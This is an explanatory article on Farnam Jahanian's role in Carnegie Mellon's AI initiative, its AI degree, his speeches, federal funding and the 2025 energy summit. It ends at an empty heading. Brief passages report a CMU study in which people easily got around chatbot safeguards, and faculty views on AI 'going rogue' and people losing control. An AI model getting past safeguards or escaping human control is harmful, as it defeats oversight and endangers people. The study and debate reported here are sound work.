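# Farnam Jahanian and Carnegie Mellon's AI strategy

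## What is the CMU AI initiative, and what was Jahanian's part in it?

Farnam Jahanian is a computer scientist and, since March 2018, the tenth president of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), a private research university in Pittsburgh. CMU AI is an initiative that the university's School of Computer Science (SCS) launched on 27 June 2017 to join the artificial intelligence (AI) research and teaching in its separate departments. Public evidence suggests that it was Andrew Moore's project, as dean of SCS at the time, rather than Jahanian's. Jahanian was then the university's provost, its chief academic officer, with less than a week left in the post. As president, he now speaks for CMU on AI.

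### Jahanian's route to the presidency

Jahanian's own research was on computer networks. He was born in Tehran, moved to the United States in 1977, earned a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin and taught at the University of Michigan from 1993. There he studied how internet routing fails and how to protect networks from attack, and he co-founded a security company, Arbor Networks, to commercialize this work. When CMU chose him as president, the Associated Press headline was *Cybersecurity expert named president at Carnegie Mellon*.

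The job that brought Jahanian closest to AI policy was running the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation, the US agency that pays for much of the country's basic research, from 2011 to 2014. Carnegie Mellon University's *Farnam Jahanian Timeline and Biography* (2018) puts the directorate's budget at almost $900 million. The head of the directorate has a good deal of say in what computing research American universities can afford to do. While there, Jahanian oversaw the National Robotics Initiative and a similar programme for big data, and he co-chaired the committee that coordinated computing research across 17 federal agencies.

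Jahanian came to CMU in 2014 as vice president for research and became provost in May 2015. In June 2017 the president, Subra Suresh, announced that he was leaving, after what WESA, Pittsburgh's public radio station, called a record-short tenure. The trustees made Jahanian interim president from 1 July 2017 and president in March 2018. The formal inauguration and its address followed that autumn. He is now in his second five-year term.

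### How AI at CMU came to sit in separate departments

CMU traces its work on AI to 1956, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon produced Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic and that the university calls the first AI program. In 1965 Newell, Simon and Alan Perlis created a Computer Science Department, which drew its first graduate students from mathematics, electrical engineering, psychology and administration. Pittsburgh Magazine's *Pittsburgh Didn't Just Join the AI Boom* describes the Terregator, a small self-driving cart that from 1983 drove slowly along a trail in the city's Schenley Park. The department separated from the university's science college in 1986 and became the School of Computer Science in 1988. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2019) calls the school the nation's first computer science college, though other accounts describe it as among the first.

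Inside the school, the branches of AI became separate departments. The Language Technologies Institute worked on language, the Robotics Institute on machines that see and move, and the Machine Learning Department, which CMU described in 2017 as the only one in existence, on learning from data. This arrangement produced specialists but did less for anyone who wanted to build a whole machine. In *Carnegie Mellon's AI Program Aims to Better Prepare Students*, Fortune's report of the launch (Vanian, 2017), Moore said the school had "done a good job of covering all the component parts" but lacked "the science of putting it all together".

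Moore told Laskowski in *Trying to wrap your brain around AI?*, a podcast for corporate technology managers, that he defines an AI system as one that understands the world and makes smart decisions based on that understanding. In a self-driving car, understanding takes up half the engineering. The car has to find fixed things such as lane markings. It also has to recognise other cars and pedestrians and predict what they will do, which takes millions of hours of earlier experience. Then it has to choose whether to speed up, slow down, brake or change how it uses its sensors. All of this must happen quickly, and the half-second trip to a distant data centre can be too slow to be safe, so Moore singled out a CMU colleague's work on placing heavy computation within 100 feet of the user.

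The items on that list involve nearly every department in the school. Cameras and steering fall under robotics, and predicting a pedestrian's next step is machine learning. The planning methods and the fast computing that supports them belong largely to the Computer Science Department. A car that takes spoken directions also needs the language researchers, and one that sometimes hands control back to a driver needs the Human-Computer Interaction Institute. Someone from software engineering has to establish that the code can be trusted.

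Moore was also concerned about a labour shortage. He told Vanian that he had learned how rare people with these combined skills were while he was a vice president of engineering at Google. In November 2016, seven months before the launch, he urged a US Senate subcommittee to prepare a million high school students for the AI industry, as Spice (2016) reported for the university in *U.S. Needs To Train More AI Experts To Stave Off Global Competitors*.

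### What the initiative consisted of

The CMU AI initiative was launched on 27 June 2017, when the university announced it and Fortune reported it. People sometimes date the launch to 2018, the year of Jahanian's appointment as president and of CMU's AI degree. In the university's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon Solidifies Leadership Role in Artificial Intelligence*, Spice (2017) counted more than 100 faculty members across the school's seven departments and nearly 1,000 students in AI research and education. He called the result one of the largest and most experienced AI research groups in the world, but did not compare it with any other. The initiative gave a common name to faculty who were already at CMU.

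Moore directed it with four colleagues, and between them they covered most of the pieces a complete system needs.

| Director | Post at the launch | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Moore | Dean of SCS | Machine learning and data mining |
| Jaime Carbonell | Director, Language Technologies Institute | Computer processing of human language |
| Martial Hebert | Director, Robotics Institute | Computer vision and robotics |
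| Tuomas Sandholm | Professor of computer science | Decisions under imperfect information, including the poker program Libratus |
| Manuela Veloso | Head, Machine Learning Department | Teams of robots that plan and act together, as in robot soccer |

All five already held the posts in the middle column. Spice mentioned no budget or new positions for the initiative, and no power over what the departments taught or whom they hired. Moore called the initiative a "framework".

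The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *CMU receives $1M gift to support machine learning research for 'social good'* (2017) reported that Uptake, a Chicago data analytics company, had given $1 million for a fund within CMU AI. This gift is the only money that can be traced to CMU AI by name. Roni Rosenfeld, a professor of machine learning, was to lead the fund, and students and faculty would use it to work with charities and government agencies on public problems. The newspaper also reported that the initiative was meant to attract more investors and funding, a plainer reason than the university had given.

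The school did have one working tool for coordination, a seven-layer diagram of AI called the AI stack. Moore compared it to a building where the people on each floor use results from the floor below and pass their own work up. Computer chips and memory are at the bottom, followed by systems that manage data, machine learning, and methods for choosing between options. Applications are at the top, and Moore split them into machines that must act alone and machines that advise a person. He told Laskowski that the school used the stack when hiring faculty and helping graduate students find an area to work in. A machine learning researcher, for instance, could see who might supply computing support and who might use the results.

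So the idea had some practical effect on the school, but its authority came from the dean. Moore, who ran SCS and also directed CMU AI, had little need to give the initiative powers of its own. Organisationally, it was a coordinating label, useful for raising money and explaining the school to outsiders, and its influence depended on who was dean.

### The undergraduate degree in AI

The most lasting result of SCS's work in this period was a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence. *Carnegie Mellon Launches Undergraduate Degree in Artificial Intelligence* (Spice, 2018) announced it on 10 May 2018 as the first at any US university, and teaching began that autumn. Its director was Reid Simmons, a robotics professor who was just finishing two and a half years at the National Science Foundation, in the directorate Jahanian had once run.

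The school, which had about 735 undergraduates, planned for at most 100 AI majors across the upper three years, or 30 to 35 new ones a year. Students took the same core computing courses as everyone else in their first year and chose the major in their second. AI majors took the same mathematics and computer science as other majors, with additional work in statistics and probability, computational modelling, machine learning and symbolic computation. Simmons said the computer science degree teaches methods for a wide range of tasks, while the AI degree concentrates on how complex inputs such as images, language and large databases are used to make decisions or extend what people can do.

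Simmons also promised a strong emphasis on ethics and social responsibility, including independent projects in areas such as health care and transport. Six SCS departments were to supply the teaching, and faculty from the humanities, public policy and engineering colleges were to help teach the ethical and social material. The degree therefore brought departments together for a few dozen students a year, as CMU AI was supposed to do for the school. Unlike the initiative, it had a curriculum, an admissions limit and a director with a defined job.

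When announcing the degree, Spice said CMU AI had almost 200 faculty, up from more than 100 eleven months earlier. The increase probably came from counting people well beyond the original initiative's seven departments rather than from hiring, since the new figure included faculty working in areas "that range from art to public policy".

### CMU AI after Moore

Moore left in 2018 to lead AI at Google's cloud computing division. Tom Mitchell, a machine learning researcher, became interim dean that October, and the university then named Hebert permanent dean from 15 August 2019 (Carnegie Mellon University, 2019). Hebert won a second term in June 2024 and was still dean in mid-2026, when the school was about to be renamed after a donor, Kenneth C. Griffin. One of the five original directors has therefore run SCS for most of the initiative's existence. Nobody appears to have succeeded Moore specifically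 as director of CMU AI.

The name "CMU AI" later came to cover students, faculty and staff from across the university, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page known here from an unofficial copy stored in April 2026. If the copy is faithful, the university's claims also grew. The claim to have one of the largest AI groups in the world became a claim to have the largest, and the claim to the first AI degree at a US university no longer mentioned the US. The university does not always use the name. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Deploys the Future of AI*, from September 2025, describes the same mission in nearly the same words, but with "Carnegie Mellon University" where the web page has "CMU AI".

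Most newer projects have started under other names. The university has a separate Responsible AI initiative, which draws on philosophy, economics and public policy as well as computing. In 2024 it launched the Open Forum for AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Launches New Initiative for Human-Centered AI* lists the Omidyar Network and the NobleReach Foundation as funders, along with the university itself. In 2026 CMU advertised a new post, assistant vice president for data and AI, with a university-wide remit for AI. According to the advertisement, Built In's *Assistant Vice President for Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the job is to bring AI and automation into administrative work. The post is in Computing Services, and the advertisement mentions no authority over research or teaching.

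### Who deserves the credit

The case for Jahanian's involvement rests on his position as provost. He led the university's schools and colleges and had significant responsibility for its budget, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2017), so he oversaw Moore's school. He also knew the federal funding of computing research better than almost anyone on campus. With that background, he probably knew about the school-wide AI initiative before its launch, and he may well have encouraged it.

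No public evidence shows that Jahanian played a part in CMU AI. Spice quoted Moore, Hebert and Veloso in the launch announcement, which does not mention Jahanian, and Vanian quoted only Moore. This is weak evidence, since a school's press release naturally features the school's own people and the president's office was in upheaval that month, June 2017. The announcement of his presidency nine months later is stronger evidence, because it listed his achievements at length and left out CMU AI. Carnegie Mellon University (2018) included a $20 million renovation of classrooms, two research centres that opened while he was provost, new programmes in behavioural economics and a major in computational biology. His Carnegie Mellon University biography in late 2026 mentions neither the initiative nor the AI degree.

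The degree is a slightly different case, because Jahanian was president when SCS announced it and some biographical accounts say he oversaw it. That fairly describes his position, but Moore and Simmons were the ones who explained and defended the degree in public.

The university does credit Jahanian with overseeing its launch of the Advanced Robotics for Manufacturing Institute, a related project from the same period. The institute is an independent body with more than $250 million in public and private support, compared with the $1 million that went to CMU AI.

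## What does Jahanian say AI offers, and what does he say universities owe society?

Jahanian says AI will speed up scientific discovery, create new industries and kinds of work, and improve teaching. He says universities owe society broad access to education and a fair share of the benefits, and that they must earn back the public's trust. Most of his argument is about jobs and opportunity, and he has said little about the safety of AI systems themselves. He does not appear to have commented publicly on catastrophic risk, people losing control of AI, or calls to pause its development.

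### The 2018 inauguration address

Jahanian made this argument before he applied it to AI. His *Inauguration Address* (2018), given on 26 October, describes a duty that comes with technology of any kind. It mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage of university history about Newell, Simon and their colleagues.

Jahanian introduced that duty with a 2017 column about Pittsburgh's revival by David Brooks of the New York Times. Brooks gave CMU some of the credit but warned of a "layer of prosperity" that had not reached working-class neighbourhoods. Jahanian quoted this warning and agreed with it, adding that a growing number of people "cannot even imagine a pathway to entry" into the new economy. He then said the greatest obligation of modern universities is to mitigate any effects of their technology that "might diminish human dignity and opportunity".

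His remedy was to have scientists and engineers work with people from other fields. Philosophers, artists and economists would help them see what was possible, while ethicists, humanists and policy experts would guide the work. Behavioural scientists would then measure its effect on people.

This is a sensible way to design technology, but it only partly answers Brooks's worry about who shares in the prosperity. An ethicist might help engineers build a safer self-driving lorry, but a driver could still lose their job to it. The most relevant commitment in the address was a $50 million gift for undergraduate scholarships from Tod Johnson, a CMU trustee, and his wife Cindy. It was the largest scholarship gift in the university's history at the time, though it could help only people who got into CMU.

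### How the duty came to cover AI

Fifteen months later, Jahanian (2020) made the connection to AI himself in *How higher education can adapt to the future of work*, an essay for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. He predicted that automation and AI would contribute to "tremendous prosperity in the long run" and also to a "growing chasm between the best and least educated". He cited an estimate by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that 14% of its members' jobs were highly automatable and that technology would radically change another 32%.

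The essay is more practical than the address. Jahanian wanted universities to teach creativity, communication and critical thinking alongside digital skills, and to combine depth in one subject with breadth across several. He said companies could treat training as a long-term investment, governments could use tax policy to encourage it, and research universities could work more closely with community colleges. He also suggested income share agreements, under which students receive financial aid and later pay back a percentage of their earnings.

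Jahanian saw AI as part of the solution as well as part of the problem. He thought learning software that adapts to each student could narrow achievement gaps between racial and income groups. CMU had released its own tools for this, the OpenSimon Toolkit, for free in 2019. Jahanian described narrower gaps as a potential benefit and gave no results.

### Faster discovery, new jobs and better teaching

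Jahanian gave his fullest account of what AI offers in a conversation with Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip design company Arm. They spoke in front of students on 25 August 2025, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture Series*, and Arm released the recording on 18 September. Carnegie Mellon lists it as "On Education With and For AI".

Jahanian asks most of the questions in the first 26 minutes or so of Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 9*. Haas then says that AI is starting to do the work new engineers at Arm used to train on, and that the company's head of people has asked whether to keep hiring as many graduates. He asks Jahanian what universities should do about it.

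Jahanian's answer was to teach students how to learn. If the half-life of a skill is five years, as he put it, a graduate who will work for 40 or 50 years cannot rely on what was current at graduation. He would still teach the foundations of a discipline, along with problem solving, communication and the ability to work with people in other fields. CMU's engineering college had already developed master's programmes that bring AI into subjects such as civil and chemical engineering.

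Haas also asked whether CMU would enrol more or fewer engineers and scientists in five or ten years. Jahanian did not answer, and talked instead about how their skills would change. He was more direct about employment in general, saying that some jobs will disappear, many will change, and new ones will appear that "we haven't even dreamt of". History partly supports this prediction, but the people who lose work may not be the ones who get the new jobs, which was his own worry in his 2018 and 2020 texts.

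His most concrete claims are about scientific discovery. He described a CMU laboratory that automates experiments so that chemists, biologists and materials scientists can run them remotely. In the search for a new drug, for example, machine learning can narrow the possibilities and the automated equipment can run the physical tests. In Nuwer's *Farnam Jahanian* (2026), an interview published in Scientific American on 16 June, he went further and said AI could "compress the discovery cycle at an unprecedented rate". He did not quantify the gain in either interview.

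Haas asked how far AI was from truly thinking and inventing. Jahanian did not expect it to "mimic human intelligence", because nobody has a model of what human intelligence or creativity is. In his view, AI augments people by taking over routine mental work, as machines took over much physical labour. But he also agreed, "absolutely yes", that AI could help produce ideas people perhaps could not reach themselves, and said this was already happening.

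The first part of that answer is weaker than it sounds, because developers train AI systems on examples and don't need a theory of intelligence. A system can also outperform people at a task without working the way a brain does. Jahanian acknowledged that others disagree with him about mimicry. His doubts about it are weak evidence of whether he thinks AI is dangerous, since a very capable system could do harm without resembling a human mind.

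Carnegie Mellon University's *Navigating the AI Era with a CMU Focus on Critical Thinking* (2026) reported that instructors across disciplines had redesigned courses to use AI as a teaching tool, aiming to help students exercise more curiosity, creativity and critical thinking. It is harder to establish whether this works. In March 2025, Marsha Lovett, CMU's vice provost for teaching and learning innovation, pointed out that a learner may perform better with an AI tool, but that "it's a totally different question whether they have learned more".

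### Access, fair sharing and public trust

Jahanian usually presents these obligations as good for universities and the country too. He told Nuwer that ensuring the benefits of innovation are broadly shared is both a moral and a strategic imperative. While arguing for federal research money, he also said he wanted to "rebuild public trust in higher education" by showing people what they get from it and keeping it accessible. He did not discuss whether people should trust AI systems.

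Jahanian's examples of access are mostly about getting students to CMU. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Arm CEO Rene Haas Talks AI at President's Lecture Series* (2025), he cited the university's Pathway Program and doctoral fellowships funded by SoftBank and Arm as ways to help talented students attend regardless of their family's resources.

Jahanian's tone has become more optimistic since 2018. In his inauguration address, he asked universities to work against whatever might diminish people. In a July 2026 thank-you letter to supporters, he wrote that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, "said it best" in that year's commencement speech. Huang had said that a society which engages with technology "openly, responsibly and optimistically" expands human potential far more than it diminishes it. That assurance comes from someone whose company sells the hardware.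 The change in Jahanian's tone is one of emphasis, and a thank-you letter is bound to be cheerful. Huang also told the graduates to build AI responsibly and spread its benefits to as many people as possible, as Ynetnews' *'This is your moment'* reported.

Jahanian does discuss one direct drawback of AI, its energy use. He told Haas that data centres' share of US electricity use could rise from 2% to about 12% within a few years. He called for investment in energy infrastructure and research into the effects on the environment and climate. About three dozen CMU faculty members had written a couple of dozen white papers on energy and AI that summer.

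### What he has said about AI safety and regulation

Jahanian has come closest to taking a position on AI safety in a December 2023 letter to supporters whom Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) calls its ambassadors. He mostly celebrated the university's achievements in AI, including a student-built robot that destroys the eggs of an invasive insect, but he also mentioned a CMU study that found people could easily get around the safeguards on leading chatbots. He wrote that the research "speaks to this need for federal oversight" and that companies should do more to prevent misuse.

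So Jahanian has supported federal oversight of AI, at least in general terms, but he did not say what the government should require or which systems it should cover. The letter also describes a proposal from two CMU deans, Ramayya Krishnan and Martial Hebert, for a federally funded rapid response team on AI. Jahanian reported it with evident pride but did not argue for it himself.

Three months earlier, Jahanian had spoken at CMU when Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an executive order on generative AI, which produces text and images. He praised Shapiro for recognising "the potential and the urgency of this moment", according to a news report republished by CMU. The order covered the state government's own use of AI and did not regulate the companies that make it.

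Jahanian gave the welcome at a conference on the ethics and governance of generative AI, which CMU held with the law firm K&L Gates on 10 and 11 March 2025. Carnegie Mellon University's *Experts Tackle Generative AI Ethics and Governance at 2025 K&L Gates–CMU Conference* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI moves so fast that "our development of ethical and policy frameworks has to keep up". He did not suggest that AI developers should slow down.

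Jahanian says very little beyond this, but that does not mean he dismisses the larger dangers. Haas did not ask about them, and neither did Nuwer in the published interview. Jahanian may think the subject is for specialists, or he may be reluctant to take sides when his own faculty disagree.

### The faculty who do talk about catastrophe

They disagreed in public at the conference, where Jahanian had just given the welcome. Zico Kolter directs CMU's Machine Learning Department and sits on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He also leads a four-person OpenAI panel that can halt the release of systems it finds unsafe, according to The Tribune's *AI's humanity takeover not on this professor's watch*. On stage, he said AI that could replace a year of a person's work would open up "a mind-boggling array of possibilities in terms of risk", and that there was less time to prepare than people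 think.

In *From emotional bonds with chatbots to the impact of AI*, a Post-Gazette report, Robinson-Johnson described a clash between Kolter and a CMU colleague, Carol J. Smith. Kolter said it would be "very hard to kill everyone", but that if people lost control of the world, there would be a very high chance of a disaster in which large numbers could die. He nevertheless objected to the idea that AI is not ready for use because nobody can validate or verify it, an idea he thought did "a great disservice to us".

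Smith compared the release of AI to letting unregulated microwaves into people's kitchens. She seemed especially bothered that Kolter trusted OpenAI with the technology partly because somebody else would build it if OpenAI did not. Another panellist asked how anyone could keep a foot on the gas without knowing where the road was heading.

Smith did not want to stop AI development, however. She praised the commitment of a 24-year-old campaigner in a "Pause AI" shirt, but said a pause "gives a lead to the organizations that have all the resources". Like her, Kolter took the dangers seriously but did not call for a halt. They disagreed mainly about how much assurance the public should have before companies release these systems. When Robinson-Johnson asked Kolter afterwards whether he had slowed or stopped any OpenAI project, he declined to say.

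Anand Rao, who teaches responsible AI at CMU, warned of "a catastrophe in the making" in the headline of a Fortune commentary (Rao, 2025, *I've been a thought leader on operationalizing AI for over 35 years*). In September 2026, when leaders of several AI companies were calling for a global slowdown, a CMU specialist in AI security said the risk of AI going rogue was real but the dire warnings were misplaced, according to CBS News' *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"* (2026).

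### The money and institutions behind the words

CMU's main fund for AI ethics, the K&L Gates Endowment for Ethics and Computational Technologies, predates Jahanian's presidency. K&L Gates gave $10 million for it in 2016. The endowment sponsored the 2025 conference, part of a series that began in 2018. Computer scientist Hoda Heidari and philosopher Alex John London now lead the initiative, an arrangement close to the collaboration Jahanian described at his inauguration. The initiative also gives critics a platform. The organisers of a conference on AI in medicine, announced for 5 November 2026, wrote that enthusiasm for AI had contributed to "inflated expectations" (Carnegie Mellon University's *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*).

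The Block Center for Technology and Society studies the social and economic effects of technology. Keith Block, a software executive and CMU trustee, and Suzanne Kelley gave $15 million to found it in 2018, Jahanian's first year as president, and Block spoke at Jahanian's inauguration. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported in November 2023 that people from the centre had testified to Congress and spent the summer discussing responsible AI with officials and companies. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, addressed issues they had discussed, including transparency from AI developers. Shapiro's administration also sought the centre's help with Pennsylvania's AI governing board.

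The commitment most directly relevant to Brooks's complaint came much later and is much smaller. Jahanian pledged $3 million over five years to Pittsburgh on 16 June 2026, the day Scientific American published his remarks about sharing the benefits of innovation. According to Carnegie Mellon University's letter, some of the money will support Rec2Tech, a city programme that gives young people access to technology and teaches them to use it. The rest will go to public infrastructure such as green spaces and routes for pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Jahanian did not say how much each would get, so the technology share could be well under $3 million.

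The pledge averages $600,000 a year. CMU's research support passed $650 million in 2025, according to figures TribLive took from an earlier letter by Jahanian, though a university cannot freely spend research grants on parks. Jahanian had also cut $33 million from expenses for the 2025–26 academic year, and he cited "significant financial headwinds" as the reason the help for the city was limited.

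## How has he presented Carnegie Mellon as a national centre for AI?

Jahanian tells governments and funders that federal money for university research makes the United States richer and more secure, and that CMU is already strong in the fields the government cares about most. He can cite CMU's defence contracts, AI institutes and new laboratories as evidence. But federal agencies pay for about 63% of the university's research, which makes it vulnerable to federal cuts. In July 2025 CMU hosted President Trump while it was suing his administration over research funding.

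### The case for federal money

CMU made a short version of this argument on 13 February 2019, two days after Trump launched the American AI Initiative, which directed federal agencies to prioritise AI research. Carnegie Mellon University's *Statement on White House Launch of the American AI Initiative* (2019) "enthusiastically supports" the plan and urges Congress and the administration to spend more on AI research. Jahanian did not sign the statement, which uses "we" throughout, and the only name on it is Jason Maderer's, a media relations director. As president, Jahanian presumably approved it, but it is better evidence of the university's position than of his own.

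Jahanian has since made the case himself, telling Nuwer that federal support for universities had strengthened the economy for more than 75 years and that weakening it risked "eroding our national and economic security". He wanted the government to make large, sustained investments in AI, advanced manufacturing and quantum computing, without neglecting curiosity-driven research. In a March 2025 letter, reported in WVIA's *CMU president pens letter addressing federal funding turmoil, China ties*, he said CMU had added about 40 cents from its own funds and donors to every federal research dollar in 2024.

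He usually cites the internet and life-saving medical treatments as examples of what the money buys. They show that public research can bring enormous benefits, but they are the famous successes, and a government can't tell from them how much the next dollar will yield or why CMU should get it. He argues that CMU should get the money because it fits the country's priorities. In his State of the University address in March 2026, he listed AI for science, robotics, energy and cybersecurity, and said these strengths gave CMU a "first-mover advantage", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Jahanian Says This Moment is Tailor-Made for CMU*.

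Presenting a university as vital to national security can attract unwelcome scrutiny. In March 2025 Congress asked CMU and five other universities for detailed information about their Chinese students, alleging that China was placing researchers in American institutions to obtain sensitive technology. Jahanian said CMU was reviewing the request and would keep supporting its international community.

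### What federal agencies pay CMU to do

In February 2019 the Army activated its AI Task Force at CMU's National Robotics Engineering Center, with the university as the hub. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Hosts Activation of U.S. Army AI Task Force* (2019) calls CMU "the birthplace of AI itself". CMU has a serious claim to that title because of Newell and Simon's work, but so does Dartmouth College, which hosted the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name.

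A month later the Army Research Laboratory chose CMU to lead a group of universities in a $72 million research programme. Carnegie Mellon University (2019) explained that the Army was collecting more video, sound and text than its analysts could examine. The researchers would develop software to sort this material, help people make decisions faster and control autonomous machines. The programme paid for fundamental research that the universities could publish.

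These are the main federal AI partnerships since the 2019 statement:

| Federal partner | Year | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Research Laboratory | 2019 | $72 million over five years, for several universities | Fundamental research on military data, decisions and autonomy |
| Army Futures Command | 2020 | No sum announced | Prototypes that turn AI research into tools for the Army |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 2023 | $20 million over five years | AI tools for decisions in disasters and public health |
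| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 2024 | $6 million | Methods for testing and evaluating AI systems |
| Department of Defense | 2025 | Up to $1.5 billion over five years | Running the Software Engineering Institute |
| NSF | 2025 | About $6.6 million over three years | Helping mathematicians use AI and computer-checked reasoning |

The Software Engineering Institute, which CMU has run for the Defense Department since 1985, is by far the largest item. It works on software and cybersecurity as well as AI, so only part of the money is for AI. The $1.5 billion is also a maximum, and the Air Force committed $416,000 when it awarded the contract, according to ExecutiveGov's *Carnegie Mellon University Books $1.5B Contract for DOD R&D*.

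Carnegie Mellon University's *Government, CMU and SEI Leaders Celebrate 40 Years of Advancing Software* reported that Jahanian cited the renewal as evidence of the government's continuing commitment to the institute. That is a fair reading, but the renewal has a lower ceiling than the previous five-year extension, which was worth up to $2.7 billion, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Contract Renewed by Department of Defense*. The lower ceiling does not prove that spending will fall. A more direct sign of strain is that CMU let go 10% of the institute's staff and cited its reliance on federal funding, according to *Timeline*, Franklin's (2026) chronology of federal actions affecting Pittsburgh's universities.

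The three civilian awards total $32.6 million, less than half the value of the Army Research Laboratory programme. The larger NSF award created the AI Institute for Societal Decision Making. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Leads NSF AI Institute for Societal Decision Making* describes the institute as a collaboration to build tools that people can understand and trust in a crisis. The $6.6 million for mathematics is an estimate from a copy of the NSF's award record, *Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics*, which lists $4.1 million as committed so far.

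The NIST centre is the most relevant to AI safety. Its researchers develop ways to measure whether AI systems are reliable, secure and fair, and whether they protect privacy. Carnegie Mellon quoted Jahanian as saying this would help businesses and consumers "better understand and trust emerging technologies". He presented testing as a way to get more use out of AI, much as he had described the Army's work as good for both defence and economic growth.

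### The new buildings and the automated laboratory

Private donors have paid for much of what Jahanian shows visitors. In May 2021 the Richard King Mellon Foundation, a Pittsburgh charity, gave CMU $150 million, its largest grant ever. Carnegie Mellon University's *A Transformational Grant for Science and Technology Programs at CMU* (2021) lists $75 million for a science building, $45 million for a Robotics Innovation Center and $30 million for an institute for advanced manufacturing. The science building, which CMU expected to cost $210 million, was still under construction in March 2026.

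The Robotics Innovation Center opened on 27 February 2026 at Hazelwood Green, a former steel mill site in Pittsburgh. In 2021, CMU planned a $100 million building of up to 150,000 square feet, with tall spaces that researchers could rearrange, large testing areas and room for new companies. It wanted teams to be able to develop a robot, test it at full size and start a business without leaving the site. The centre is too new to judge whether this works.

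Jahanian also lists the AI Science Foundry among CMU's "big bets". It combines AI, robotics and automated laboratory work with large-scale computing, data storage and access to experimental facilities. The 2021 plans included a forerunner, a remotely run "cloud laboratory" of the kind he later described to Haas.

Automated laboratories of this kind usually work in a loop. A scientist sets a goal, such as finding a material that conducts heat well, and an AI model suggests which samples to test. Software turns the suggestions into instructions for robotic instruments, which prepare and measure the samples. The measurements go into a database, and the model learns from them and suggests the next batch. The machines can run overnight, and a good model avoids many useless tests. The method suits experiments that robots can repeat quickly and measure reliably. It is much less useful when a result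 takes months or the scientist doesn't yet know what to measure.

The Foundry is the practical basis for Jahanian's claim that AI can speed up discovery. It would be stronger evidence if CMU published how much time or money the Foundry had saved on particular problems.

### How far CMU depends on federal agencies

Jahanian said in the March 2026 address that CMU spent more than $727 million on research, including about $456 million (63%) from the federal government. If federal support fell by a tenth, CMU would lose about $46 million a year, well over the $33 million he had already cut from the 2025–26 budget. The comparison is rough because some costs end when a grant does, but the university would still have to maintain its laboratories and decide what to do about the people who work in them.

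CMU's endowment pays for 9% to 10% of its annual budget, compared with what Jahanian described as an average of 18% to 25% elsewhere, so CMU has less of a cushion than some universities. Support from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia is growing, but it is unlikely to replace all government funding for basic research.

By May 2026 NSF funding had slowed. In a letter to staff published by Carnegie Mellon, Jahanian wrote that seven months into the fiscal year, the NSF had made only 25% as many awards as usual and committed 43% as much money. Congress had rejected large cuts for 2026, but the administration proposed more for 2027. He warned of a "new and reduced baseline" for research funding. CMU still had strong credit ratings and an operating surplus, though the surplus was shrinking.

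### The Energy and Innovation Summit

The summit on 15 July 2025 was Jahanian's biggest opportunity to present CMU as a national centre for AI. Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, convened it at CMU. More than 900 technology and business leaders attended, according to a letter from Jahanian published by the university. Trump was the main speaker, and Josh Shapiro, the state's Democratic governor, also took part.

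Jahanian opened the event and joined a panel called "The AI Race And How To Win It". Carnegie Mellon University's *Energy and Innovation Summit Brings Government and Industry Leadership to CMU* quotes him as arguing that the country "cannot win the AI race without winning the race for talent". The argument suits a university president's interests, but it is also reasonable. He had made a related point to the administration when he opposed its treatment of international students.

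Trump announced more than $92 billion of investment in Pennsylvania. He said over $56 billion was for energy infrastructure and over $36 billion for data centres, as Blackmon reported in a Substack newsletter. Fifteen companies made announcements, and those that gave job figures together promised more than 40,000 construction and permanent jobs, according to the Tribune-Review's *Energy and innovation aren't the same as money and power* (2025).

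There is reason to be cautious about the total. The Allegheny Front's *Trump came to Pittsburgh to promote AI in Pennsylvania* (2025) reported that companies had announced some of the projects before and gave few details about when or how they would build them. Most of the data centres were planned for the eastern part of the state, far from Pittsburgh. Speakers barely mentioned climate change, and ExxonMobil's chief executive came closest to discussing it. Almost all the energy money was for natural gas and its infrastructure, with some hydropower and nuclear projects.

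CMU's academic contribution was the 29 faculty papers on AI and energy that Jahanian later mentioned to Haas. CMU released them the day before the summit. Zico Kolter and Costa Samaras led the work. The papers covered four subjects: supplying AI's energy, sustainability and protecting communities, cybersecurity and defence, and speeding up discovery. So they addressed some of the environmental questions that the speakers on stage mostly avoided.

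### The opposition on campus

Carrie McDonough, a CMU chemistry professor, wrote an open letter against the summit that 31 faculty and staff and 10 students and alumni signed. They objected to the administration's cancellation of research grants, its treatment of transgender people and its revocation of student visas, including those of CMU students. The government had ended two CMU students' visas in April and reinstated them later that month. In Axios' *Trump visit sparks protests at Pittsburgh AI summit*, McDonough said the government had terminated her own research projects.

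*Trump's scheduled summit at Carnegie Mellon meets backlash* (Trotter, 2025) reports that a separate petition had 1,452 signatures by the end of 7 July, including about 600 from students and 300 from alumni. That day McDonough and others met Jahanian and asked him to move the summit off campus, withdraw CMU as host and hold a public meeting before the event. McDonough said the university's leaders were "generally very understanding", but doubted that they would move the summit. It took place on campus as planned.

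At a rally beside the campus, environmental groups warned that data centres would use large amounts of water and electricity and add to air pollution, Pittsburgh's Public Source reported. Sustainable Earth, a CMU student group, wanted companies to meet the new demand with renewable energy. Surveillance also came up indirectly inside the summit, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said AI could search large amounts of data for signs of another attack like that of September 11.

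Anthony Cacciato, president of CMU's College Republicans, welcomed the event. He called Trump's visit "a great honor" and thought the attention could bring state and federal investment. Robert Strauss, a CMU economics professor, opposed any attempt to stop Trump from speaking, but said a campus might be the wrong place for a private corporate event with no question-and-answer session.

### Why Jahanian hosted the summit

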